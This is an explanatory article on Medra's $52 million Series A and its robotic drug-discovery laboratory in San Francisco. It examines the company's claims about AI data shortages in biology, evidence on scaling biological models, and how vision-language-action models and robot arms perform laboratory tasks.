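# Medra's $52 million funding round and its robotic laboratory for drug discovery

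## What did Medra raise, and what is it building?

Medra is a San Francisco company that uses general-purpose robot arms and artificial intelligence (AI) software to run biology experiments for drug developers. On 11 December 2025, it announced a $52 million Series A, a young company's first large round of investment. The investment firm Human Capital led the round, and earlier backers Lux Capital, Neo and NFDG also took part. The new investors were Catalio Capital Management, Menlo Ventures, 776, Fusion Fund and others whom the company did not name.

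The deal brought Medra's total funding to $63 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025), which also lists Human Capital among the existing investors. The other $11 million came from smaller pre-seed and seed rounds. Live Forever Club's *Medra bets on AI and robotics to automate the modern lab* (2025), published three months earlier, also gives the $11 million figure.

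In a round like this, investors buy newly issued shares, so the money goes to the company rather than to earlier shareholders. Pre-seed and seed money usually pays for a first team and a prototype, while a Series A usually pays for growth once the company has a product and some customers. The size of the round reflects what investors expect of Medra, not whether its robots work. Medra's announcement gave no valuation, so it doesn't show how much of the company investors bought for $52 million.

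Medra's funding round came about four months before its new laboratory opened, though some reports from spring 2026 present the two as one piece of news. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Medra, a developer of AI-powered lab robots and scientists* (2025) reported that Medra planned to spend the money on a larger team, better robots and software, and a fully automated laboratory due to open in 2026.

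### The company's history

- **2022:** Michelle Lee founds Medra.
- **2022–2024:** Lee tries to sell standardised boxes for growing cells, then ends every pilot.
- **September 2025:** Medra launches publicly.
- **11 December 2025:** Medra announces the Series A.
- **February 2026:** News of a lease at 1301 Folsom Street appears.
- **April 2026:** The laboratory there, Medra Lab 001 (ML001), opens.
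- **June 2026:** Medra announces a project for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

In the June announcement, Medra said it had raised "over $60M", which is consistent with the December total and doesn't suggest new funding in between. Medra doesn't appear to have raised another round by early December 2026, and the DARPA project seems to be its latest major news.

Lee grew up in Taiwan and moved to the United States at fourteen. She studied chemical engineering, interned at SpaceX in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Stanford. She was on her way to a professorship at New York University when DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shape of a protein, in 2021. She told Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab* that she asked herself why the program had worked, and concluded that it could learn from fifty years of measured protein structures.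 Other questions in biology had no comparable data, and only more experiments could supply it. In a 2023 talk at Stanford, published as Stanford eCorner's *The Potential of Robotics*, she described the company's purpose as helping biologists scale up research until it can change lives.

Lee's first product, a standard box for cell culture (growing cells outside the body under controlled conditions), failed. Many laboratories culture cells every day, and she reasoned that one box could do the work for all of them. In the pilots, however, every laboratory wanted the work done differently. In 2024 she stopped and rebuilt the hardware and software so that Medra could rearrange them for each customer. When Lee was the only employee, Medra's first customer signed a six-figure contract based on a slide presentation and photographs of a robot arm she had borrowed from a friend. The need for variety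 seems to have lasted. Core Memory reports that more than 85 per cent of customers arrive with a request that Medra has never carried out before.

### From a biological target to an approved drug

Medra works in drug discovery, the early part of the long process of creating a drug. Drug discovery runs from the choice of a target to a candidate ready for safety studies and trials in people. The target is usually a protein whose activity researchers believe drives a disease. They first test that belief, for instance by switching off the protein's gene in cells and watching whether signs of the disease recede. Then they look for molecules that act on the target, sometimes by screening many thousands of them. The few that show an effect, known as hits, rarely make good drugs as they are, so researchers alter them over many rounds until they bind the target more tightly, avoid acting on other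 proteins, last long enough in the body and withstand manufacturing.

Researchers next run preclinical studies, testing the candidate in cells and animals to learn what harm it does and at what dose. In the United States, the developer must submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration before giving the drug to people. Phase 1 trials mostly test safety and dose, typically in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for the first signs of benefit in patients, often a few hundred of them. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in groups that can number in the thousands. The regulator then reviews all the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug, though most candidates that enter trials never reach this review.

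Medra said in its December announcement that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion, and blamed slow, manual and fragmented work in discovery and preclinical research. Estimates that large normally include money lost on failed candidates. Human trials alone commonly take six years or more, and ML001 does not run them. Its robots can directly shorten only the work before trials, and could affect the trials themselves only by supplying better candidates.

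### Antibodies, assays and protocols

Much of the early work at ML001 concerns antibodies, proteins that each attach to a specific target molecule. The immune system makes antibodies against viruses and bacteria. Drug developers look for antibodies that attach to proteins involved in disease. For example, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab is an antibody that attaches to HER2, a protein that some tumours carry in excess.

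A scientist checks whether a candidate antibody attaches to its target by running an assay, a laboratory test that measures one property. A common assay for binding uses a plastic plate with 96 wells. The scientist coats the wells with the target protein, adds a different candidate to each, waits, and washes away whatever has not attached. The scientist then adds a second antibody, which carries an enzyme and sticks to any remaining candidate, followed by a chemical that changes colour in the presence of the enzyme. A stronger colour in a well means that more of the candidate has stayed on the target.

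The protocol is the written step-by-step procedure for the experiment. It specifies the amount of each liquid, the order of the steps, how long they take, the temperature and the number of washes. Small departures can change the result. For example, washing too gently leaves unattached antibodies in the well, which give a false signal, while washing too roughly can strip off real binders. Even a careful protocol leaves out habits that experienced scientists pick up over years and often never write down. In her interview with Core Memory, Lee gives the example of an experiment that starts to work after thirty more seconds on a vortex mixer, a device that shakes a tube rapidly.

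### Fixed motions and general-purpose arms

Laboratories have automated protocols like this one for decades. The usual machine is a liquid handler, which moves a row of pipettes over a flat deck to programmed positions. Larger installations add an arm that passes plates between instruments. An engineer programs each motion in advance, and the equipment can repeat it thousands of times. This works well for a company testing a large collection of molecules with one settled assay, but much less well for a protocol that changes every week, because a different tube or a new instrument can require new programming and fittings.

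The instruments also have to accept commands from a computer. According to Core Memory, laboratories can automate about five per cent of bench instruments this way. Manufacturers designed the rest for use by hand, with lids to lift, buttons to press and rotors to balance.

Medra leaves those instruments as they are and puts a robot arm beside them. The general-purpose arms come from a manufacturer that also supplies Toyota's factories. Cameras near the grippers and over the benches show where a lid or a tube is, and the software adjusts the arm's movement to fit, whereas a conventional machine would return to a stored position. Scientists can change the procedure with instructions in ordinary language. Medra calls the robots, sensors and control software Physical AI. Separate software plans experiments and interprets results. Medra renamed it from Scientific AI to the AI Experimentalist in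 June 2026.

It is uncertain how many instruments Medra's platform can automate. At its launch in September 2025, Medra said the platform could automate up to 70 per cent of the instruments scientists already use. By the following spring the figure was 75 per cent, but sources differ on whether Medra had reached it. Core Memory gives it as Lee's estimate of what Medra could reach if it succeeds. Giguère (2026), in *How Medra built the largest autonomous lab in the United States*, presents "more than 75%" as something the system can do now. Giguère was writing for Robotiq, which makes the grippers on Medra's arms and has a product to sell. None of these sources lists the instruments it counted, so Lee's more cautious version is safer to rely on.

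Conventional automation has also become more flexible. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, builds laboratories from wheeled carts that staff can rearrange, each carrying a robotic arm and an instrument. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a February 2026 demonstration in which conference visitors suggested experiments by typing plain-language commands. By the afternoon, the carts were running dozens of experiments at once. Flexibility alone therefore does not set Medra apart, and the company is betting instead on arms that can use equipment built for people.

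### Medra Lab 001

ML001 occupies a three-storey, 38,000-square-foot industrial building in San Francisco's South of Market district. Medra's previous laboratory had 4,000 square feet and a handful of robots. Malone Méndez reports in *AI firm Medra grabs SoMa industrial lease for research lab* that the company planned to use part of the Series A for a laboratory with 100 robots. Medra says it built ML001 in 77 days.

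Core Memory's reporter, who visited for the opening, found about a hundred robotic arms on the third floor, each next to a different instrument. A small wheeled robot carried plates and pipette holders around the room, bumping into chairs. The staff had grown from 15 in November to 45, and five customers had experiments scheduled. Medra's December announcement had described robots that run experiments autonomously from end to end, but people still unpacked and loaded the supplies, and the system could not tell one colourless liquid from another.

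That same month, Giguère described "hundreds of robots" already "in production" with partners that include the drug company Genentech. The reporter's count and the original plan both suggest about one hundred robots, and in June Medra itself described the projects at ML001 as a select closed beta, a trial with a few chosen users. It listed work on antibody discovery, protein engineering, gene editing and cell biology, with some assays running and others still in development. Customers can send their experiments to ML001 or have Medra install robots at their own sites.

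### Is it the largest autonomous lab in the United States?

In an autonomous lab, machines carry out experiments and software chooses at least some of the next ones. Medra's claims about the size of its lab grew over time. In December 2025 Bloomberg Law reported that the company intended to build "one of the largest" in the country, and Malone Méndez's report on the lease in February used the same words. In April Giguère called ML001 the largest without comparing it with any other lab, and by June Medra was making the same claim.

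No independent ranking of autonomous labs appears to exist. There is also no agreed measure for comparing them, and different measures give different results.

Medra's case is fairly good on floor space. Its most direct competitor for the title of world's largest is a pair of laboratories that Ginkgo is building for the federal government at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state. Six days before Medra announced its funding, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Breakthrough AI-Driven Biotechnology Platform at PNNL* (2025) that the two "together will be the world's largest". The first, AMP2, studies microbes that live without oxygen and takes up only 1,800 square feet, according to EMSL, the research facility that houses it. Ginkgo's deal to build it was worth $4.6 million, against $47 million for the second,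 M2PC, according to SynBioBeta's *Biomanufacturing Scale Up*. M2PC is to have more than 100 analytical instruments and 32,000 square feet, which would bring it close to ML001 in floor space. But Kelly's claim is about a future laboratory, while ML001 is already running. The schedule in EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability* has construction of M2PC starting in October 2026 and the first outside users arriving in fiscal year 2029.

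Lila Sciences, a start-up that Medra named as a partner at its launch, is another possible rival for the title. It is building a platform that runs experiments in a robotic laboratory, and its disclosed funding is $550 million, according to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*. That is almost nine times Medra's total and could pay for a laboratory larger than ML001, though funding alone doesn't establish a laboratory's size.

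The claim is weakest on throughput, the number of experiments or samples a laboratory can process in a given time, which is arguably the measure that matters most to a drug developer. Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion has a robotic system in Salt Lake City that can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Each is a tiny test in one well of a 1,536-well plate, which a microscope then photographs, so the figure can't be compared directly with a count of the longer and more varied procedures that Medra's arms perform. It is also debatable whether Recursion's system counts as autonomous, since that depends on how far software chooses the next experiment. Medra gave no weekly total in its December or June announcement.

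## Is a shortage of experiments holding back AI in biology?

Medra's case for building ML001 is that AI now designs molecules faster than laboratories can test them, and that AI models of biology lack the experimental data they need for training. If both claims are true, Medra can sell fast experiments to companies that need to test designs and to those that need data to train models.

### Designing molecules and testing them

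When Medra announced the AI Experimentalist in June 2026, Lee said that as models get better at predicting new molecules, the bottleneck moves to checking the predictions. People outside Medra have made much the same point. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Anandkumar (2026) argues that science has always had enough ideas but lacked the money and time to test them in a laboratory.

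Latent-Y, a software agent from Latent Labs, shows how fast design has become. A researcher types in a goal, such as blocking a particular inflammatory protein. The agent, which runs on a large language model, searches the literature, picks a site on the target's surface and uses another model to generate antibodies to fit it. It then scores the candidates, removes duplicates and sequences with known weaknesses, and outputs a list for the laboratory. Schmon, Pretorius, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Y*, tried the agent on nine targets, and laboratory tests confirmed binders for six. The candidates were nanobodies, which are small, simple antibodies. Among the successful targets, between 1 and 28 per cent of the tested designs attached.

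Latent Labs says its agent, Latent-Y, is 56 times faster than experts, cutting two weeks of work to five hours, but the two weeks is an estimate. Schmon and colleagues interviewed ten protein designers, who had a median of 9.8 years' experience, about how long each stage of a typical project would take them. They averaged the answers and compared the total with five runs of the agent. In the abstract they describe experts working with Latent-Y, but in the appendix they describe all five runs as fully autonomous. The experts' estimates also included time spent waiting for computers, and the 56-fold ratio fits two weeks only if nights count as well as working hours. If two weeks means 80 working hours, the speed-up is about 16-fold. The agent is clearly much faster than the experts, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

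The speed-up also covers only the work done on a computer. Schmon and colleagues write that laboratory tests remain essential, and their benchmark is a small example of the imbalance Lee describes. They gave Latent-Y 21 published papers, each about a different target, and it produced designs that passed the computer's checks for 19 of the targets. They tested designs for only one target in the laboratory, where 11 of 40 attached to it.

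But their paper only partly supports Lee. Schmon and colleagues say the scarce resource is PhD-level design expertise, which Latent-Y supplies, much as Lee says it is the resource that Medra supplies. Better design also reduces the number of tests per target. For each of the three targets where they measured binding strength in detail, they found their best binders among less than one plate of designs, whereas a traditional screen can involve many thousands of molecules. Total demand for testing will therefore grow only if cheap design leads companies to pursue more targets or run more kinds of assay on each candidate. Both seem likely, though whether more testing would yield more approved drugs is a separate question.

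### What AlphaFold2 learned from

The premise about training data comes largely from AlphaFold2, the program that made Lee reconsider her career. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on 50 years of measured structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive held around 140,000 structures in 2018, according to couteiral's *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*.

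AlphaFold2 also depends on a much larger body of data, made up of protein sequences without their shapes. Reading a sequence costs far less than solving a structure, so public databases hold billions of sequences. Before each prediction, the program searches them for related proteins in other species and aligns their sequences. Two positions that tend to change together probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would otherwise spoil its fit with the other. NeSI's *AlphaFold2 Databases*, a page from a New Zealand research computing service, lists about 2.6 terabytes of files needed to run the program, of which 1.8 terabytes is a single collection of sequences and only 272 gigabytes is structures.

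The data alone did not produce the advance. John Jumper, who led the work, has pointed out that every group in the field had the same archive, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a site that summarises interviews. An outside group later found that AlphaFold2, trained on 1 per cent of the data, still beat the original AlphaFold trained on all of it. By that comparison, improving the model helped about as much as having a hundred times more data.

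### Medra's figures

At its launch in September 2025, Medra said that the protein structures behind AlphaFold2 amounted to 0.3 per cent of the data used to train the largest AI models, which implies a gap of about 330-fold. In the same announcement, Lee said that scientific models need 1,000 times more training data to match the intelligence of current reasoning models. She seems to have kept to the larger number. TBPN Digest's *Medra raises $52M Series A to build autonomous AI scientists* (2026) says that biology models train on "three orders of magnitude" less data than models like OpenAI's o1. Both figures could be right if the 0.3 per cent describes AlphaFold2 alone and the 1,000 describes biology in general, but Medra's launch announcement included no calculation for either.

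Coverage of the December funding round added a third figure of 13,000 years, the time it would take to collect enough data at the present pace. If the existing structures took 50 years to produce, this implies a 260-fold gap. On the same assumption, the 0.3 per cent figure would give about 16,700 years and the 1,000-fold figure 50,000. The 13,000-year figure is not in Medra's September announcement. It most likely comes from the interview Lee gave for the Bloomberg Law story on the day of the funding announcement, but this is unconfirmed.

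The 13,000-year estimate is also based on a constant pace. By couteiral's count, the Protein Data Bank now holds roughly 240,000 structures, so scientists have added about 100,000 since 2018, after taking nearly half a century to add the first 140,000. At the recent rate, a 260-fold increase would take around 3,000 years. That is still far too long, but the estimate depends heavily on which years are used to set the pace.

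It isn't clear what the 0.3 per cent refers to. If it refers to all 2.6 terabytes of AlphaFold2's files, the largest AI models would have trained on nearly 900 terabytes. If it refers to the structures alone, as Medra's wording suggests, they would have trained on about 90 terabytes. Either total is possible, since the leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets.

A more basic problem is that bytes are a poor measure of what a model can learn. The structure files can be compressed to roughly a quarter of their size without losing any information, while microscope images take up enormous space. Carr, who leads the data team at the research organisation Biohub, expects Biohub's image collection to grow to petabytes. One petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, more than 330 times the size of AlphaFold2's files. A single large imaging project could therefore close Medra's gap as measured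 in bytes, but that wouldn't show that biology had enough data.

The amount of data a model needs also depends on the question. A general language model has to cover law, cookery and computer code, while AlphaFold2 was built for one well-defined question about proteins. If Medra's figure is right, AlphaFold2 used only 0.3 per cent as much data, which makes it an odd example to use for a field that needs 1,000 times more. Lee's argument is stronger without the arithmetic. She told Core Memory that data were still short for choosing drug targets, designing antibodies and working out what genes do.

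### Do biological models improve with more data?

Developers of language models have long relied on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used. If similar laws held in biology, more data should lead to better models. The evidence for this differs between models of proteins and models of cells.

Protein language models train on sequences alone, by learning to fill in missing amino acids. They assign a probability to any sequence, which researchers use to guess whether a mutated protein will still work. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models, each trained on a different yearly snapshot of a public sequence database, from 2011 to 2024. The researchers checked the predictions against 213 sets of laboratory measurements,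 using a correlation that equals 1 when the predicted ranking is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

More sequences did not reliably help. The correlation fell between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences, and it averaged only 0.38 in the best year. A small amount of laboratory data helped much more. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 10 per cent of the measurements for each protein, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80 per cent it reached about 0.675. Both figures are probably too high, because mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and test data. In stricter tests that kept positions separate, more measurements still consistently improved results, while newer sequence databases did not.

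Results were more encouraging for beta-lactamase, a well-studied enzyme. Over the years, predictions from sequences alone improved from a correlation of about 0.25 to more than 0.6. Spinner and colleagues found that training on a single earlier laboratory dataset also gave about 0.6, which the sequence-only models did not match until around 2020. This was an easy test for the model trained on laboratory data, because the laboratory datasets covered nearly the same mutations. The result still suggests that one good experiment can improve predictions as much as years of accumulated sequences.

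Some developers are more optimistic about the supply of protein sequences. Ali Madani of the protein design company Profluent told Fortune (2025) that the company's models improve mostly with the amount of training data, and that the supply is far from exhausted. Profluent trained its largest model on about 3.4 billion sequences. Biohub also trained its 2026 protein model on billions of sequences, and says that its structure predictor, ESMFold2, surpasses AlphaFold3, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*. If Madani is right, the supply of sequences is evidence against a general data shortage, though protein models do lack measurements of what proteins do.

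Results for models of cells give less support to the idea that more data helps. These models mostly train on records of which genes are active in individual cells, and the largest collections now exceed 100 million cells. DenAdel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, trained 400 models on different portions of a collection of 22.2 million cells and ran 6,400 tests on them. Performance tended to level off at a fraction of the data that developers now use, and the researchers found no clear scaling law. Most of the models stopped improving at about 1 per cent of the collection, or some 200,000 cells, according to idps, in *Biotech's AI Revolution Will Be Won in the Lab*. Adding data from cells whose genes scientists had deliberately altered did not help either.

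*Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, by the developers of the widely used cell model Geneformer, used about 104 million cells and found that performance rose steadily with model size. The groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. *Assessing Scale and Predictive Diversity in Models for Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, another study based on Geneformer, found that more data made the models better at their training task, filling in hidden genes, but not consistently better at the tasks biologists wanted them for, and that smaller models often did as well as larger ones.

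Predicting how a cell will respond when a gene is switched off is one of the most useful tasks in drug discovery, since it can indicate whether a drug against that gene's protein would work. In 2025, *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* compared two large models, scGPT and scFoundation, with a method that ignored the gene and always predicted the average response. The simpler method predicted better in most cases, although scGPT was trained on more than 33 million cells and scFoundation on more than 50 million, according to Drug Target Review. But scGPT's initial training included no cells with deliberately altered genes, so its poor result is weak evidence about what a large set of such experiments could do. The benchmark's data may also have varied too little to separate good models from bad ones.

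Newer models have done better. *SCALE* (2026) describes one that beat average-response methods on several tasks, though no method was best on every dataset. Its developers used the model to choose immune signalling proteins they predicted would have distinct effects, then tested them on donated blood cells and found different patterns of immune activation. *Stack*, a paper on another cell model, notes that recent models with such improvements still need extensive training data on the conditions researchers want to predict. That supports a narrower version of Medra's premise, that there is a shortage of experiments on particular questions.

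### Which data would help?

Some researchers reply to calls for more data that the kind of data matters more than the amount. One of them, idps, a founder of the drug discovery company Peptone, argues for small datasets made to answer a specific question. Peptone sells that approach, so his view isn't neutral, but the results for proteins and cells mostly fit it. He also points out that much published biology is unreliable. Bayer could replicate only about 25 per cent of the academic projects it took on, and Amgen could replicate only 11 per cent of the cancer findings it tested. A model trained on such results would learn many false claims.

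When Medra announced its Series A, Lee similarly complained that drug companies run millions of experiments but cannot reuse most of the data or feed it back into AI. Failed experiments are an obvious example. Scientists rarely publish them, but a model trained only on successful antibodies has little chance of learning why others fail. In one of the Latent-Y tests, 37 of 40 designs did not qualify as hits, and each of the 37 could serve as a training example.

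A failure is useful, however, only if the molecule caused it, rather than a mistake such as rough washing. The best argument for the process data that Medra's robots record is that knowing how each experiment went could help researchers tell a bad molecule from a bad test. Consistency matters for the same reason, and robots can provide it more easily than a changing group of people.

Biologists can also get more measurements without adding robots. Many of the protein datasets that Spinner and colleagues used come from pooled experiments, in which scientists grow thousands of mutated versions together and use DNA sequencing to count which survive. One such experiment can cover more than 15,000 variants without a separate well for each. *Black-box data* (2026) goes further, arguing that biologists should design measurements for machines to read, even if people can't easily interpret them, because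 only then will biology reach the scale that large models need. Medra's arms would be most useful for assays that can't be pooled, such as those that need a purified protein or several different instruments.

Core Memory reports that Medra's customers own their experimental data, including the sequences and targets, while Medra keeps what it learns about how to run the experiments. Most commercial results from ML001 will probably stay in separate private collections, unlike the Protein Data Bank, which was open for every group in the field to train on. The laboratory could therefore be very productive for its customers and still do little to fill the gap in shared data that Lee describes.

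## How do the robots carry out an experiment?

A job at ML001 begins when a customer describes a protocol to Medra, including the instruments, throughput and consumables, such as plates and pipette tips. According to Core Memory, a software agent asks the customer questions and then builds a simulation from a JSON file, which is a text file of named values. The software uses the simulation to improve the layout of arms and instruments and to run through the whole protocol before any arm moves.

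Core Memory doesn't describe what these files contain, but *ProtoAct* (2026) presents an academic system for the same kind of translation. The software breaks a written protocol into small subtasks, notes the conditions a robot should monitor, and turns each subtask into JSON commands from a fixed list. For example, an instruction to move a sample to a fresh tube might become separate commands to pick up the tube, open it, draw up 50 microlitres and release the liquid.

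The translation is difficult because protocols leave out so much. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), which describes a robot system for biology laboratories, tested five language models on protocols that people had labelled by hand. Each model received a score from 0 to 1, which fell if it missed items or invented them. The best model scored 0.71 for listing the actions, but only 0.44 for stating what must be true before each action and 0.46 for stating what should be true afterwards. If a file omits that the centrifuge lid must be open, the robot's arm could push a tube into a closed lid.

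Medra's questions to the customer presumably fill some of these gaps. A DARPA project that Medra announced in June 2026 aims to improve how its platform turns plain-language goals and written protocols into experiments that machines can run. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes AutoLabs, a system that does the same job for the national laboratory's own robots, which are slow to set up for an experiment.

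A virtual rehearsal can catch mistakes in the layout. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated laboratories in which software checks whether an arm can reach each object and whether there is enough room to set things down. They report that over 75 per cent of attempts at workflows of more than 20 steps succeeded, which still allows for many failures. A rehearsal also misses problems such as a stuck lid unless somebody has programmed them into the simulation.

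### Cameras, sensors and grippers

When the real run starts, the small wheeled robot brings supplies to the benches and the arms operate the instruments. Besides the cameras on the arms and benches, nine sensors provide readings, though Core Memory doesn't say what each one measures.

Cameras help the arm load the centrifuge, which separates mixtures by spinning tubes at high speed. Tubes of equal weight must sit opposite each other or the rotor will shake. The rotor can stop at a different angle after each run, so an arm that returned to a stored position could miss the right slot. Medra's arm opens the centrifuge, checks the rotor's angle with its wrist camera and places the tubes so that the load is balanced.

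All the arms use the same gripper model, the Robotiq 2F-140, according to Giguère, whose company makes it. The gripper adjusts its force to the object, so an arm can handle test tubes, plates and pipettes without changing tools. This flexibility probably reduces speed, because an arm holding a single pipette will fill a plate more slowly than a liquid handler that moves a whole row of them.

The cameras and sensors also help to catch mistakes. Pipettes use disposable plastic tips, which the arm picks up by pressing the pipette into them. If the arm misses a tip, the system detects the mistake and sends a notification. Medra also advertises software that detects errors with computer vision and then resumes the protocol. The difference matters for staffing because someone still has to respond to a notification.

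### What the robots record

During a run, the sensors log the exact angle of every pipette tip, how deep the arm inserts it and the time between additions of liquid. At its launch, Medra said it also captures images and logs every motion, and called the resulting process data "Infra-data". The robot's log would show how the arm added a reagent and mixed it each time, whereas a scientist's notebook might contain only the instruction to add the reagent and mix gently.

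Scientists outside Medra see the same gap in ordinary records. *Multi-modal AI Laboratory Intelligence Platform for Experiment Capture, Analysis, And Automation*, a Stanford listing for an invention available for licensing, describes laboratory work as dependent on manual training, scattered documents and unwritten know-how. The inventors want to fill the gap by recording people as well as robots.

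Medra's system logs only what its robots do, which may differ from what an expert would have done. If a scientist gets better results by shaking a tube in a particular way, that technique will appear in the log only after someone teaches it to the robot or the software finds it by experiment. The log can also miss events that no camera or sensor detects, such as a small air bubble in a pipette tip. Still, the log should make runs easier to compare, and using the same gripper on every arm removes one possible cause of differences between runs.

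### How a model turns images into movement

Medra's robots use vision-language-action models, according to TBPN Digest, but Medra hasn't explained in detail how the models work. Ren and colleagues have published the design of their own model, LabVLA, which shows how such a model can turn an instruction into movement.

LabVLA consists of two neural networks. The larger one, a vision-language model, converts camera images and a written instruction into numbers that represent the scene and the task. The smaller network combines these numbers with the current position of the robot's joints and outputs a short series of movements. The arm carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the process repeats.

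The smaller network produces a movement by starting with random numbers and correcting them in stages. To train it, Ren and colleagues take a successful recorded movement, *A*, and mix it with random noise, *ε*:

*X* = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

*X* is pure noise when *τ* is 0 and the recorded movement when *τ* is 1. The network receives *X*, *τ* and the information about the scene, and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the network has no recorded movement to copy, so it starts with fresh noise and follows its own predictions in ten small steps, ending with a smooth movement that suits the scene.

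The network can learn this only from examples, but most robot datasets come from homes and tabletops and include few pipettes or centrifuges. Ren and colleagues therefore generated most of their laboratory examples in simulation. Medra can collect real examples from its arms at ML001, which may be one of the laboratory's main advantages. Each new robot may also need fewer examples than before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a general-purpose model that adapts to completely new robots with fewer than 200 examples.

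Giguère calls Medra's version a "Vision-Language-Lab-Action model". He writes that it can perceive the laboratory, carry out experiments and improve their design, but doesn't explain what the word "lab" adds. It might mean that the model also takes in readings from instruments or sends them commands. Neither Giguère nor Medra's announcements give the model's size, its training data or its success rate.

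During her doctorate at Stanford, Lee trained robot arms to combine camera images with a sense of touch while fitting a peg into a hole. Cameras alone work poorly for this because the gripper often blocks the view just as the parts meet. Many laboratory tasks, such as putting a tube into a centrifuge, have the same problem.

### How well do these models perform in a laboratory?

Outside researchers have tested several vision-language-action models on laboratory tasks, but they have not tested Medra's. The results vary widely from task to task. In simulation, Ren and colleagues gave LabVLA 120 attempts at each of six tasks, and it succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts overall. It pressed a button every time, but picked up labware in only 49 per cent of attempts and poured liquid in 43 per cent. None of the eight other models they tested succeeded in more than half of its pouring attempts.

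They also tried LabVLA on a real arm, with four tasks that each combined several actions, such as picking up a container, pouring from it and putting it down. They trained it on 50 demonstrations of each task and ran 50 attempts under each set of conditions. The average success rate was 86.5 per cent when the bench was clear and the objects were in familiar positions. It fell to 74 per cent when they added clutter and moved the objects outside the area covered by the demonstrations. The real arm did better than the simulated one, probably because the tasks were different and the model had trained on very similar scenes.

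Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Pipette*, tested three models on 12 simulated biology tasks. The best, SmolVLA, succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts on average after training on 30 human demonstrations per task and simulated variations of them. It opened a centrifuge lid in 99 per cent of attempts, but placed a tube on an electronic balance in only 27 per cent. The lid turns on a fixed hinge, so the movement is nearly the same each time. A free-standing tube can tip over if the gripper touches it slightly too early. The arm can also grasp the tube well but release it at the wrong angle.

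A real robot in the BioProVLA-Agent tests had similar strengths and weaknesses. Its model, an improved version of SmolVLA, closed a centrifuge lid every time, but inserted a tube into the centrifuge in 48 per cent of attempts and tightened a tube's cap in 33 per cent. The robot cost only about $800. Medra's arms come from a supplier to car factories and should be more precise, but they won't by themselves solve the visual problems. When the researchers overexposed the camera, the original SmolVLA's success at tightening caps fell from 28 to 12 per cent, because transparent and reflective tubes were harder to locate.

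A model trained in one laboratory can also fail in another. In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on 25 demonstrations of removing a bottle cap. It worked in the laboratory where they recorded the demonstrations but failed in a second one with a different gripper, lighting and camera arrangement.

They then tried a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs its own programs to control the arm. It removed the cap in both laboratories. In the second, it made small test movements to work out how the camera images related to the arm's position, failed three times to grasp the cap, then changed the angle of the arm and succeeded. The first successful grasp took 49 minutes there and 62 in the original laboratory. The agent also opened an incubator door in the original laboratory, but in the second it stopped before touching the door. Each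 result came from a single adaptation run, so the experiment shows that this approach can work, but not how often it does.

These results matter for Medra because it offers to install robots at customers' sites. At ML001, it can keep the lighting, cameras and grippers much the same from bench to bench. Customers' laboratories will differ, and Medra may have to collect new demonstrations or write new software for each one. A coding agent might reduce that work, but long computations could leave expensive arms idle. In tests for *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, each trial took about 30 minutes of computing for roughly 50 seconds of movement.

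### Why small error rates matter

A success rate that looks good for one action can be far too low for a whole protocol. In the BioProVLA-Agent tests, the robot opened the centrifuge lid in 57 per cent of attempts, inserted the tube in 48 per cent and closed the lid in 100 per cent. At those rates, it would complete all three steps only about 27 per cent of the time.

More generally, if each action succeeds with probability *p* and faults occur independently, the chance of completing *n* actions without a fault is *pⁿ*.

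| Success per action | Faultless run of 20 actions | Faultless run of 200 actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 98% | 67% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

A robot that gets 99 actions in 100 right will therefore spoil most runs of 200 actions if nobody corrects its mistakes. Finding and repairing the faults may be easier than making each action more reliable. If the software repairs a share *r* of them, the rate of uncorrected faults falls from (1 − *p*) to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If 99 per cent of actions succeed and the software repairs nine faults in ten, one action in 1,000 ends in an uncorrected fault. This raises the chance of completing 200 actions from 13 to 82 per cent.

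Current research systems are some way from this. The system in *BioAgent* (2026) used two arms to carry out laboratory tasks of 20 and 31 steps, 50 times each. It completed 66 per cent of the shorter runs and 58 per cent of the longer ones, even though it could recover from some faults by itself. Both results imply a success rate of about 98 per cent per step, at which only 2 or 3 per cent of 200-step runs would finish. However, each step is a complete skill that may involve several small movements, so many protocols would need fewer than 200 steps.

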